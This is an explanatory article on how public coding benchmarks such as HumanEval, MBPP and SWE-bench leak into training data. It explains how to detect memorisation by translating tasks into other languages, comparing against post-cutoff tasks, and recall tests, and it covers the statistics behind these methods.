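# Translating coding benchmarks into another programming language to test for memorisation

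## Why coding benchmarks built from public code may be memorised

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests, which researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. The model's score is the percentage of tasks for which its code passes the tests. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. A high score is evidence of programming skill only if the model had to work the tasks out. Language models learn from enormous collections of text and code from the internet, where the best-known benchmarks are also available, often with solutions. A model may well have seen a task and its answer before being tested on it.

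One way to test for memorisation is to restate the same tasks in another programming language and see whether the score falls, since a memorised Python solution should help less when the answer has to be in OCaml. How strongly a drop indicates memorisation depends on what the tasks are, how they get into training data and what a model memorises from them.

### What a task looks like

The small benchmark that developers quote most is HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI. It has 164 short Python tasks. Each gives the model a function signature, the line that fixes the function's name and inputs, and a docstring, which describes in English what the function should do and usually adds an example or two. A task in this style might read:

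```python
def count_above(values: list, limit: int) -> int:
    """Count the numbers in values that are greater than limit.
    >>> count_above([4, 9, 12], 8)
    2
    """
```

The model writes the function body, which must pass every one of a set of tests that the prompt does not contain. For this task, the tests might check that an empty list gives 0 and that a number equal to the limit does not count. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task.

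MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) appeared a month later, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), by Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google. Its 974 tasks are plainer. Each typically has a one-sentence description followed by three assert statements, which are lines of code that compare the function's output with the right answer. The prompt includes all three statements, which are also used to grade the model's code.

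*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users report bugs in "issues", and programmers respond with "pull requests", proposed changes that the maintainers may merge. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. In the issue, a user reports that calling the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` crashes because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The model gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the files. A hidden test then checks that the same call returns the right expression. This test fails on the old code and must pass on the new code, while other tests that already passed must still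 pass, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass.

### Scoring with pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score is pass@1, also called the pass rate, which is the share of tasks whose first generated solution passes all the tests. Models generate code partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

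Drawing exactly k solutions per task and checking whether any passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c solutions that pass, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and two pass. For k = 2 there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.4.

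The formula with combinations is unbiased. If the true success rate is p, any k different attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the ratio of combinations is the share of such groups that did fail. Taking 0.4 as the model's true success rate and computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64. This method's estimates are too low on average because it treats the two attempts as draws with replacement, in which the same failed program can turn up twice. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100. The score depends a good deal on k. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt, and a further-trained version solved 77.5% with a hundred.

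### How tasks reach training data

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex was trained on 159 GB of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which already contained solutions to problems from many sources. More than ten repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that supplied part of an earlier benchmark. Tasks collected from such sources would have tested Codex on problems whose solutions were in its training data. Chen and colleagues conceded that writing problems by hand does not guarantee novelty, and some of the tasks are close to common interview questions. Still, they gathered the training data in May 2020, more than a year before HumanEval was public.

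That protection covered Codex but not models that came after the release, because HumanEval went up on GitHub with its solutions and people copied it. For *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests they came from forks, the complete copies of a repository that any GitHub user can make. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* that every openly released benchmark ends up in public view in this way, however carefully its creators made the tasks.

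MBPP was more exposed to memorisation from the start. Its crowdworkers could consult the internet while writing problems, so some solutions may be older than the benchmark. Austin and colleagues recognised this, and also that a task like reversing a string is bound to occur in any large body of code.

The answer to a SWE-bench task is public before the task exists, because each task is made from a merged pull request. The fix is already in the project's history and normally in later versions of the code, and release notes describe it. People also discuss the benchmark and post solutions. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, distinguishes verbatim copies of a test item, paraphrases, the source document without the question, and later discussion of the benchmark. It argues that these raise scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees. A filter that looks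 for the benchmark's files would find only some of these forms.

Benchmark prompts can also enter the training data through a model's users. People who test a commercial model send it the benchmark's prompts, and if the company later has a sample of real usage annotated for training, that sample can include those prompts. Matton and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it.

Synthetic data is harder to judge. Developers now have models write large numbers of practice problems and solutions, then train new models on them. If the model that wrote the problems had seen HumanEval, they may be reworded HumanEval problems. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by GPT-3.5. Synthetic training sets have since grown much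 larger. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), the report on a family of open models, reports 259 million synthetic programming tasks in the training data and still lists MBPP among its evaluations.

Synthetic training data can resemble a benchmark without copying it, because there are only so many short, self-contained exercises that a person would think to set, and a large enough synthetic set may cover most of them. When Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set, to one model's training data, its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP but did not change on 161 freshly written problems. The added data seems to have helped with HumanEval in particular. But the fresh problems were also harder, so the experiment does not show whether the gain came from copied problems or from a lot of practice at HumanEval's level of difficulty.

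### Contamination, memorisation and inflation

People often use "contaminated" to describe three different problems with a benchmark. Strictly, a benchmark is contaminated if its tasks, solutions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. Memorisation means that the model can reproduce or draw on a specific training item. A score is inflated if it is higher than the same model would get on equally difficult tasks it had not been trained on. Contamination does not always lead to memorisation, nor memorisation to inflation, and inflation can have other causes.

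Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorisation and score inflation separately. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with some of the labelled examples from a test set. To measure memorisation, they hid the labels and compared how often the model filled them in correctly for seen and unseen examples. They then trained the model on the task itself and measured how much better it did on the seen examples. They called this difference exploitation, and it corresponds to inflation. In one run, with 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation was 15% and exploitation was below 1%. But when the test examples came early in training, exploitation reached 17%, higher than the measured memorisation, so a direct test can show little recall even when the score is well above what it should be.

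These experiments used small models to sort sentences into a few categories, and Magar and Schwartz warn that the results may not apply to larger models. The distinction between storing test items and using them has held up better than the specific figures. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews later experiments that deliberately planted test items in training data, and concludes that language models both store such items and use them.

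A score can even rise on tasks that the model was never trained on in any form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, further trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, on altered copies of half of MBPP. Accuracy rose by 2 points on that half and by 7 points on the other half. With exact copies, the gains were 17 and 9 points. Recall of individual answers cannot explain the gains on the unseen half. Related benchmarks mostly did not improve across their experiments, so the model seems to have learned something about the benchmark's style rather than become better at programming.

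Developers can also inflate a score without contaminating the training data. If a team trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on HumanEval, the published score overstates the model's ability. Matton and colleagues count this as contamination, but it seems better to treat it separately because no search of the training data would find it.

Showing that a model can recite a task does not show how much the recitation raised its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives some of the strongest evidence of memorisation in a real benchmark. It reports that every leading model tested could reproduce some repairs or task details, and that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. Even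 in this case, contamination was only part of the reason. An audit of 138 tasks that models often failed also found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

### Why filters miss altered copies

Developers try to remove benchmark tasks from the data before training. The standard method is n-gram filtering, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or symbols. A program searches the training data for any run of, say, 13 words that also appears in the benchmark, and discards whatever matches. Yang and colleagues recount that OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3 and matching stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4. The method needs little enough computation to run on trillions of words, and it catches verbatim copies well.

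It catches little else. Take the `count_above` task from earlier, with this solution:

```python
return sum(1 for v in values if v > limit)
```

Another programmer, or a model producing synthetic data, might write:

```python
total = 0
for x in nums:
    if x > cutoff:
        total += 1
return total
```

The two do the same job but do not share even two consecutive symbols, let alone thirteen. A Java version would differ even more, although the filter might still catch a copy that kept the English description word for word. Matching shorter runs catches more copies but also discards unrelated code that happens to share a common phrase. Similar wording also does not mean that two tasks are similar. Matton and colleagues compare an instruction to return true if a string is a float with one to return true if it is a verb. The instructions differ by a single word, but the first task is trivial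 and the second is hard.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for what they call semantic duplicates, items with the same underlying task in a different form, and found at least one for every MBPP problem. For example, one MBPP solution flattens a nested list with a stack, and its duplicate does so with a recursive function. They then ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates for Codeforces problems. All the filters together removed 10.87% of those and 0.57% of the duplicates for MBPP problems.

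Their definition is broad enough to count a training item that poses a more general problem or supplies the key idea. Flattening a nested list, for example, is a stock exercise that any programming course might include, and a filter strict enough to remove every such item would also remove a good part of what a model ought to learn. The low removal rates mean that a developer's assurance of having filtered the data covers little more than verbatim copies, though not that the filters let through 99% of a set of leaked answers. Yang and colleagues trained models on rephrased and translated test items and showed that copies which get past an n-gram filter can still raise scores a great deal.

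Better searches use one model to find passages of similar meaning and another to judge whether they match, but they need the training data, which few developers publish. Outsiders, who have only the model's answers, can compare its pass rate on the original tasks with its pass rate on three other kinds of task. Post-cutoff tasks were first published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training, so the model cannot have seen them in their published form. Translated variants keep the task but restate its interface and tests for another programming language, so a remembered solution no longer runs unchanged. Rewritten variants keep the language and behaviour but change the wording, names, layout or code, which should lower the pass rate more for a model that relies on the exact text than for one that works the problem out.

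## What a drop in pass rate after translation can and cannot show

A translation test works only if memorised Python solutions are little help in OCaml and a model that works the tasks out does about as well in either language. Some benchmark builders also use translation to prevent contamination. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes translating a Python benchmark into Java, C#, PHP and other languages for this purpose.

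Translating a benchmark from Python into OCaml guards against memorisation only if remembering the Python solutions doesn't help the model solve the tasks in OCaml. To attribute a fall in pass rate to memorisation, one must also assume that the model is as good at OCaml as at Python, and that the translation did not damage the tasks. Real tests rarely meet these conditions, and simple algebra shows what happens when they don't.

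### Splitting the gap into parts

Treat each pass rate as a sum, in percentage points:

original score = skill in source language + M

translated score = skill in target language + tM − E

Skill here means the pass rate the model would reach on these tasks if it had never seen them. M is the benefit of memorisation, the points that exposure adds to the original score. The carry-over share t is the fraction of that benefit that survives translation: 0 if the memory is useless in the target language, 1 if it helps as much as before. E is the loss from faulty translation, for instance when a test still expects output in a form that only Python produces. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

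gap = language penalty + (1 − t)M + E

where the language penalty is skill in the source language minus skill in the target language. Only the middle term has anything to do with memorisation, and it covers only the part of M that translation destroyed. A model that has never seen the benchmark will still show a gap if it writes worse OCaml than Python, or if some of the translated tests are wrong.

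M is hard to measure directly because this requires comparing the model with a version of itself that never saw the tasks. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) gave two copies of a model the private answers to different halves of a set of new SQL and Python tasks, so that only one copy had seen the answer to each task. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the language. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model has a copy that never saw the tasks, so outsiders have to estimate M from gaps.

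Tests that use reworded questions face the same problem. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) splits the score gap between published and reworded questions into an effect of exposure and an ordinary gap that the rewording would cause anyway. The ordinary gap can be large. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that clean models lost about 21 points on a paraphrased version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, because the paraphrases made the questions harder. Deliberately contaminated models showed gaps no bigger than that.

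### Using new tasks to remove the language penalty

Post-cutoff tasks give an estimate of the ordinary gap. The model cannot have memorised them, so M is zero and their gap consists of the language penalty and E. If both of these are the same size for old and new tasks, subtracting the new gap from the old one leaves (1 − t)M. Suppose a model gets these pass rates:

| | Python | OCaml | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
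| Old tasks | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Post-cutoff tasks | 50 | 40 | 10 |

This model's pass rate drops by 10 points in OCaml when memorisation plays no part, and by 15 points on the old tasks. The extra 5 points equal (1 − t)M, where M is the benefit of memorisation in Python and t is the share of it that survives translation. If half survives, M is 10, and the model would have scored 70 on the old Python tasks without having seen them. If none survives, M is 5, and if 80% survives, M is 25. The four pass rates are equally consistent with all three values of M, so t has to be estimated another way, such as by an experiment that plants tasks in training data.

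If t is 0.5, memorisation adds 10 points, so the raw gap of 15 is too high and the corrected figure of 5 is too low. Any benefit that carries over to the translated benchmark makes the corrected figure too low. The raw gap is too high whenever the language penalty and E together exceed tM, the carried-over points that are missing from the gap because they raise both pass rates.

Economists call this kind of estimate difference-in-differences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* to check a test based on rewritten code. The estimate depends on the ordinary gap being equal in the two sets of tasks, which nobody can verify because the ordinary gap on the old tasks cannot be measured on its own. Opoku and Banahene measure the ordinary gap on questions that were never public, decide in advance how far it might differ from the ordinary gap on the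 benchmark, and widen the result by that allowance in both directions. An allowance of 3 points would turn the 5 in the example into a range from 2 to 8, before accounting for sampling error. In simulations where the two ordinary gaps differed by 5 points, intervals with no allowance contained the true value only 44.5% of the time.

Comparing the two Python scores, 80 and 50, without OCaml would not by itself show memorisation, because new tasks are often harder than old ones and a model's knowledge goes stale. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions that were all settled after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, a difference that a simple before-and-after check would have counted as leakage.

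A sudden drop at a model's training cutoff is better evidence of memorisation than a gradual decline. Zhang and Stadie looked for such a drop in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that records when each programming problem first appeared. Compared with models trained later, GPT-4o lost 9 points at its own cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9.5, with no significant change at the other dates tested. These are 2024 models, but the method works for any model with a known cutoff and enough dated tasks from before and after it.

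The wording of the tasks matters too. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems, and the decline after the cutoff disappeared. They conclude that the decline is a fragile sign of contamination. Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that rewriting weakens the model's memory of the problems, which would remove the decline even if contamination had caused it. In a translation test, a safe precaution is to put old and new tasks through the same process, including the translator and prompts.

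### Writing new tasks to match the old ones

Researchers can write new tasks to match the benchmark instead of collecting ones that appeared after the cutoff. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 mathematics word problems modelled on the GSM8k benchmark and introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Annotators saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of solution steps. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k.

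Several checks suggested that GSM1k closely matched GSM8k. Annotators asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both. Drops of up to 8% on GSM1k for some models therefore looked like overfitting to GSM8k. The strongest models of the time dropped little or not at all.

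If new problems in the source language are as hard as the originals, the difference between old and new scores is M, unaffected by t, which is an advantage over translation. But the difficulty has to match very closely. The 161 new problems that Matton and colleagues used alongside HumanEval were harder than HumanEval, which left their result open to two readings. *ConStat* (2024) shows that comparing averages alone gives false alarms when one benchmark is easier, and uses the scores of reference models to correct for the difference in difficulty.

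Contamination can also raise scores on new tasks written in the benchmark's style. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with MBPP showed that training on some of a benchmark's tasks can raise scores on the rest. If the comparison tasks resemble the benchmark that closely, this gain appears in both sets and cancels out, leaving the benefit of having seen particular tasks.

### Memorisation without a gap

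If t is 1, memorisation adds as much to the translated score as to the original, and no gap appears. Opoku and Banahene deliberately produced a similar case using reworded questions instead of translation into another programming language. They trained StableLM 2, a small open model, on 100 GSM8k problems and compared its improvement on them with its improvement on 100 problems left out of training. Accuracy rose by 18 points on the exact training wording and by 21 points on paraphrases the model had never seen. Anyone comparing originals with paraphrases would have found a gap of −3 points and had no reason to suspect memorisation.

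A gap can also vanish because its parts cancel. A model may be better at the target language than at the source language, which makes the language penalty negative and offsets some of the drop from lost memory. The translation may also make tasks easier, for example by adding type declarations that specify what the function should return, which makes E negative. Comparison with post-cutoff tasks can correct for both effects, but not for a high t.

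### Floors, ceilings and unequal difficulty

The algebra assumes that a one-point drop in pass rate means the same at every level of performance, which fails most clearly near zero. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), an early before-and-after comparison, found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo solved any post-cutoff problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Translating those problems could not have lowered the pass rate, however weak the models were in the target language. The correction would then subtract nothing, and would count the whole language penalty on the old tasks as memorisation.

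The same thing happens, less visibly, if the model is very weak in the target language. When the tasks get harder, its OCaml score can fall only a little, while its Python score can fall a long way. The new gap is then smaller than the old one for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Zhang and Stadie had a version of this problem when comparing models. Their leakage estimate for a Qwen model was not significantly above zero when they compared it with GPT-5, but rose when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

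When a pass rate is near 100%, memorisation has little room to raise it, because it can only help with tasks the model would otherwise fail. Suppose a model would solve 90% of a benchmark in Python and 60% in OCaml without having seen it. If memorisation lets it solve half of the tasks it would have failed in Python and a quarter of those it would have failed in OCaml, its scores rise to 95% and 70%. The gap is then 25 points, against 30 on new tasks of equal difficulty. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives a corrected figure of −5 points, even though memorisation raised both scores and fixed a larger share of the failures in Python.

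Opoku and Banahene ran into a ceiling effect when they leaked 100 science questions to a model. Its correct answers rose from 46 to 100 on the original questions, and from 42 to 98 on versions with reworded questions and the same answer options. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), a paper on the theory of testing, notes that no change of scale can separate people who answered everything correctly, because the data lack the information needed to do so. The same is true of models that solve every task, and the remedy is to give them harder tasks.

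Unequal difficulty also causes problems in the middle of the scale, because the size of the unexplained drop depends on what one assumes stays constant between new and old tasks. In the worked example, translation from Python to OCaml lowers the model's pass rate from 50% to 40% on new tasks and from 80% to 65% on old ones. If the language penalty is a fixed 10 points, the model should score 70% on the old tasks in OCaml, so 5 points of the drop are unexplained. If the penalty is a fixed share, the model should lose a fifth of its 80% and score 64%. It scored 1 point more than that, so this comparison gives no evidence of memorisation. A statistician might prefer to assume a fixed proportional change in the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Translation takes the odds on new tasks from 1:1 to 2:3, and the same proportional change on the old tasks would take 80% to about 73%, which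 leaves about 8 points unexplained.

*A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) notes that the central assumption of difference-in-differences depends on the scale of the outcome, which limits the method's use for outcomes such as pass or fail.

There is some evidence that the loss is roughly a fixed share of the original score. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 721 LeetCode problems in several languages. The gap between Java and Haskell grew from 8 points for GPT-3.5 to 17 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-5, but as a share of the Java score it was 36%, 38% and 31%. One likely cause is that code with the right idea fails to compile more often in Haskell, which loses more points when the model has the right idea more often. The models may have memorised some of these problems, so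 the figures are not a clean measure of the penalty. Still, they make it risky to subtract a gap measured on hard new tasks from one measured on easy old tasks.

Matching difficulty reduces the problem, as long as the match does not rely on the tested model's own scores, which memorisation may have raised. Human solve rates or older models' scores are better measures of difficulty. If there is no good match, an analyst can at least report the result on more than one scale.

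### Paired statistics and error bars

Most coding benchmarks have so few tasks that chance can noticeably affect the pass rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is then √(p(1 − p)/n). For a pass rate of 80% on HumanEval's 164 tasks, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

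A translation test can do better than comparing two such intervals, because every task appears in both languages. Miller recommends working with the difference on each task. Tasks that the model solves in both versions, or in neither, contribute nothing to the gap. Call the number solved only in the original b and the number solved only in translation c. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

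Suppose that of 164 tasks, a model solves 110 in both versions, 20 only in the original and 8 only in translation. Its pass rate falls from 79.3% to 72.0%. This gap of 12 tasks, or 7.3 percentage points, has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 14. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would widen the interval to about −2 to 17, and the gap would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

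The significance test for this paired comparison is McNemar's, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies to the 164 HumanEval problems under different prompts. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), here 144/28 or 5.1, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the paired and unpaired methods on 40 pairs of models and finds that pairing is typically 2.15 times as efficient.

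Some of those 28 tasks may have switched between pass and fail by chance. A model that solves 56 of the tasks half the time would produce 28 such differences, on average, between two runs in the same language. These would split about evenly between the two directions, which is why the test uses the imbalance and not the total. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running the original benchmark twice measures this noise, and making several attempts per task reduces it. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly, four attempts halve the variance of a score. Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero instead, because that changes the behaviour under test.

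Testing 164 tasks in ten languages gives less information than testing 1,640 independent tasks, because a task that is hard in Java is usually hard in Rust. Miller accounts for this by grouping the versions of each task when computing the standard error. On MGSM, a set of maths problems translated into several human languages, this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Ten separate tests at the 5% level would also have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if they were independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to many models at once and corrects for the number of comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published error bars are 40 to 60% too small.

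The corrected figure is noisier than the raw gap because it also includes the error in the gap on new tasks. With 164 old and 164 new tasks, and as many one-sided results as in the example above, its standard error would be about 4.5 points. A corrected figure of 5 would have an interval from about −4 to 14. Dividing by 1 − t to recover M widens the interval to between −8 and 28 if t is 0.5. A test would need roughly a thousand tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

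Opoku and Banahene's simulations show that the correction can make the test much less sensitive. With 200 published maths questions, the raw gap revealed a planted 10-point advantage 96% of the time. When they also required the result to hold up against 60 private questions, with an allowance of 2 points, the detection rate fell to 5%. With 800 published and 200 private questions, it rose to 58%.

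## Evidence that models have seen and remember benchmark tasks

Several groups have looked for memorisation of coding benchmarks without translating the tasks. They search published training data for the solutions, test what a model can recall about a task when the code is withheld, and measure how much of a model's output matches the benchmark's reference solution. These studies leave little doubt that models have seen many benchmark tasks and can reproduce some of the solutions, but they are much weaker evidence of how much this raises scores.

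### Benchmark solutions in open training data

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for benchmark answers. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched parts of the Pile, a large collection of text and code, and the Stack, a large collection of openly licensed source code. They looked in the GitHub part of the Pile and in 60 GB of Python from the Stack for programs similar to the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 MBPP tasks.

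To search the data, a program first slid a window of the solution's length across it, one character at a time, and scored each stretch by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Dolos, a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism in programming homework, then scored the 500 closest stretches for each task. It compares the grammatical structure of programs, so new variable names or indentation make no difference. Riddell and colleagues kept the higher of the two scores, on a scale up to 100.

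Edit distance and structural comparison each catch copies that the other misses. One MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different by comparing the list's length with that of a set made from it. The Stack contains a function called `is_simple` that does the same for a graph. This match scored 79 on edit distance but 93 on structure. A near-exact copy of another solution scored 91 on edit distance but 0 on structure, because someone had commented out most of the code.

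Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen if its best match scored 100:

| | Found in the Pile | Found in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The Stack's creators had already filtered out text that matched these two benchmarks, so the last column consists of what their filter missed.

The percentages could be too low or too high. The search covered one solution per task and only part of each collection, so it would miss a Java version of a HumanEval solution elsewhere in the Stack. A score of 100 also does not guarantee the same program. The MBPP solution for counting positive numbers got a perfect structural match with a function that counts numbers of zero or below. Even when the training data contains similar code, the model may not connect it to the task. The Stack had at least ten programs similar to the solution for one MBPP task,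 which asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, still failed the task by adding up every number below n.

Models did far better on tasks with close matches in their training data. StarCoderBase solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP tasks whose solutions most resembled programs in the Stack, its training set, and 22% of the tenth whose solutions resembled them least. This comparison alone does not show memorisation, because easy exercises are also the ones people most often write and post.

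To test whether memorised tasks were simply easier, Riddell and colleagues compared models trained on different data. The Stack had perfect matches for 104 of the 500 MBPP solutions, and the Pile had matches for only two of those. StarCoderBase, trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 tasks and 33.8% of the others. CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the 104 and 19.6% of the whole set, or about 22% of the others. The 104 tasks were therefore not easy for a model that had mostly not seen their solutions. The two models differ in more than their exposure to MBPP, but this is good evidence that seeing the solutions helped StarCoderBase.

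The same check does not work for HumanEval. Of the 20 solutions found in the Pile, 16 were also in the Stack, so neither model can serve as the unexposed one.

### Recall when the code is withheld

When the training data are private, researchers have to test the models for memorisation. A model that can describe the fix for a SWE-bench task without access to the repository was probably trained on that fix.

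OpenAI began to suspect that its models remembered tasks from SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, has hidden tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when Django had introduced it. This flaw in the tests made the memory visible, because a model working from the description alone would have had little reason to add the parameter.

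OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, over 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, fix and tests, and adapted its questions to the models' answers. A second model graded how much new information about the task each answer contained.

Some published examples are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a task ID and a phrase from a Django issue, which said that the login code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The model reproduced the fix, including the file, the method and the new condition. The phrase reveals part of that condition, but it does not mention a missing password, which the fix also covers.

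Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library, and named the file and method they came from. The fix deleted these lines, so the answer shows that the model remembered Astropy's old source code, which it could have read anyway in a normal test. Recalling code that the fix added would be stronger evidence.

Gemini 3 Flash gave the clearest example. Given only a task ID, it produced details of the task description word for word and the complete fix, including the line numbers. The fix only changes the end of a text pattern in two places, but nothing in the prompt indicated what it was.

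Because GPT-5 had the answers, it could have given them away in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues instead had people divide each issue into pieces and reveal them to the model one at a time. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It also doesn't compare the results with tasks that the models could not have seen. The closest comparison is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark built in a similar way, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no complete word-for-word fix.

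Pass rates are a poor substitute for this kind of questioning, because a model can remember a task and still fail it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, for instance because the tests require details that the description leaves out. A low score on such tasks does not show that the model does not remember them.

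In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) compare models' performance on SWE-bench with their performance on tasks from other projects, a comparison missing from OpenAI's examples. They gave models the text of an issue and the name of the repository, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the real fix. OpenAI's o3 got up to 76% right on SWE-bench Verified. On 245 tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model got more than 53%. Training data very probably include those projects too, so the difference suggests a cause specific to SWE-bench or to the projects it uses.

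A model can also find the right file from general knowledge of a project. For example, one issue about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects an option, and the issue's sample code imports `linear_model`. A programmer who knows scikit-learn would look in the `linear_model` folder without having seen the issue before. Liang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on issues that contain no file paths or import statements. But some projects have more predictable file names than others, and a model may know SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well without remembering particular issues. Comparing accuracy on SWE-bench with accuracy on outside projects cannot by itself distinguish these explanations from memory of the tasks.

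Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that the fix had changed from each file and asked models to rewrite them, without giving the functions' names or inputs. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' output matched the real code for SWE-bench tasks, against at most 18% for other benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because one of the other benchmarks is in C#, and another gives models much less to work from, with task descriptions that average 15 tokens, compared with 451 in SWE-bench Verified.

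### How much reference code models reproduce

Researchers can check whether a model uses its memory while working by comparing the code it writes with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this with coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and revise their code over many steps. In each of the 186 tasks, the agent starts with a written specification and an empty folder, and has to build a whole software project that passes hidden tests. The specifications and tests are new, but each task is based on a public GitHub project. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look that project up.

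Ding and colleagues cut the code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens. If G₁₂ is the collection of runs in the generated code and R₁₂ is the collection in the reference code, then

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

If a generated project has 10,000 such runs and 4,000 of them also occur in the reference project, containment is 40%. Because containment is a share of what the model wrote, a model that reproduces a small part of the original and writes little else still scores high.

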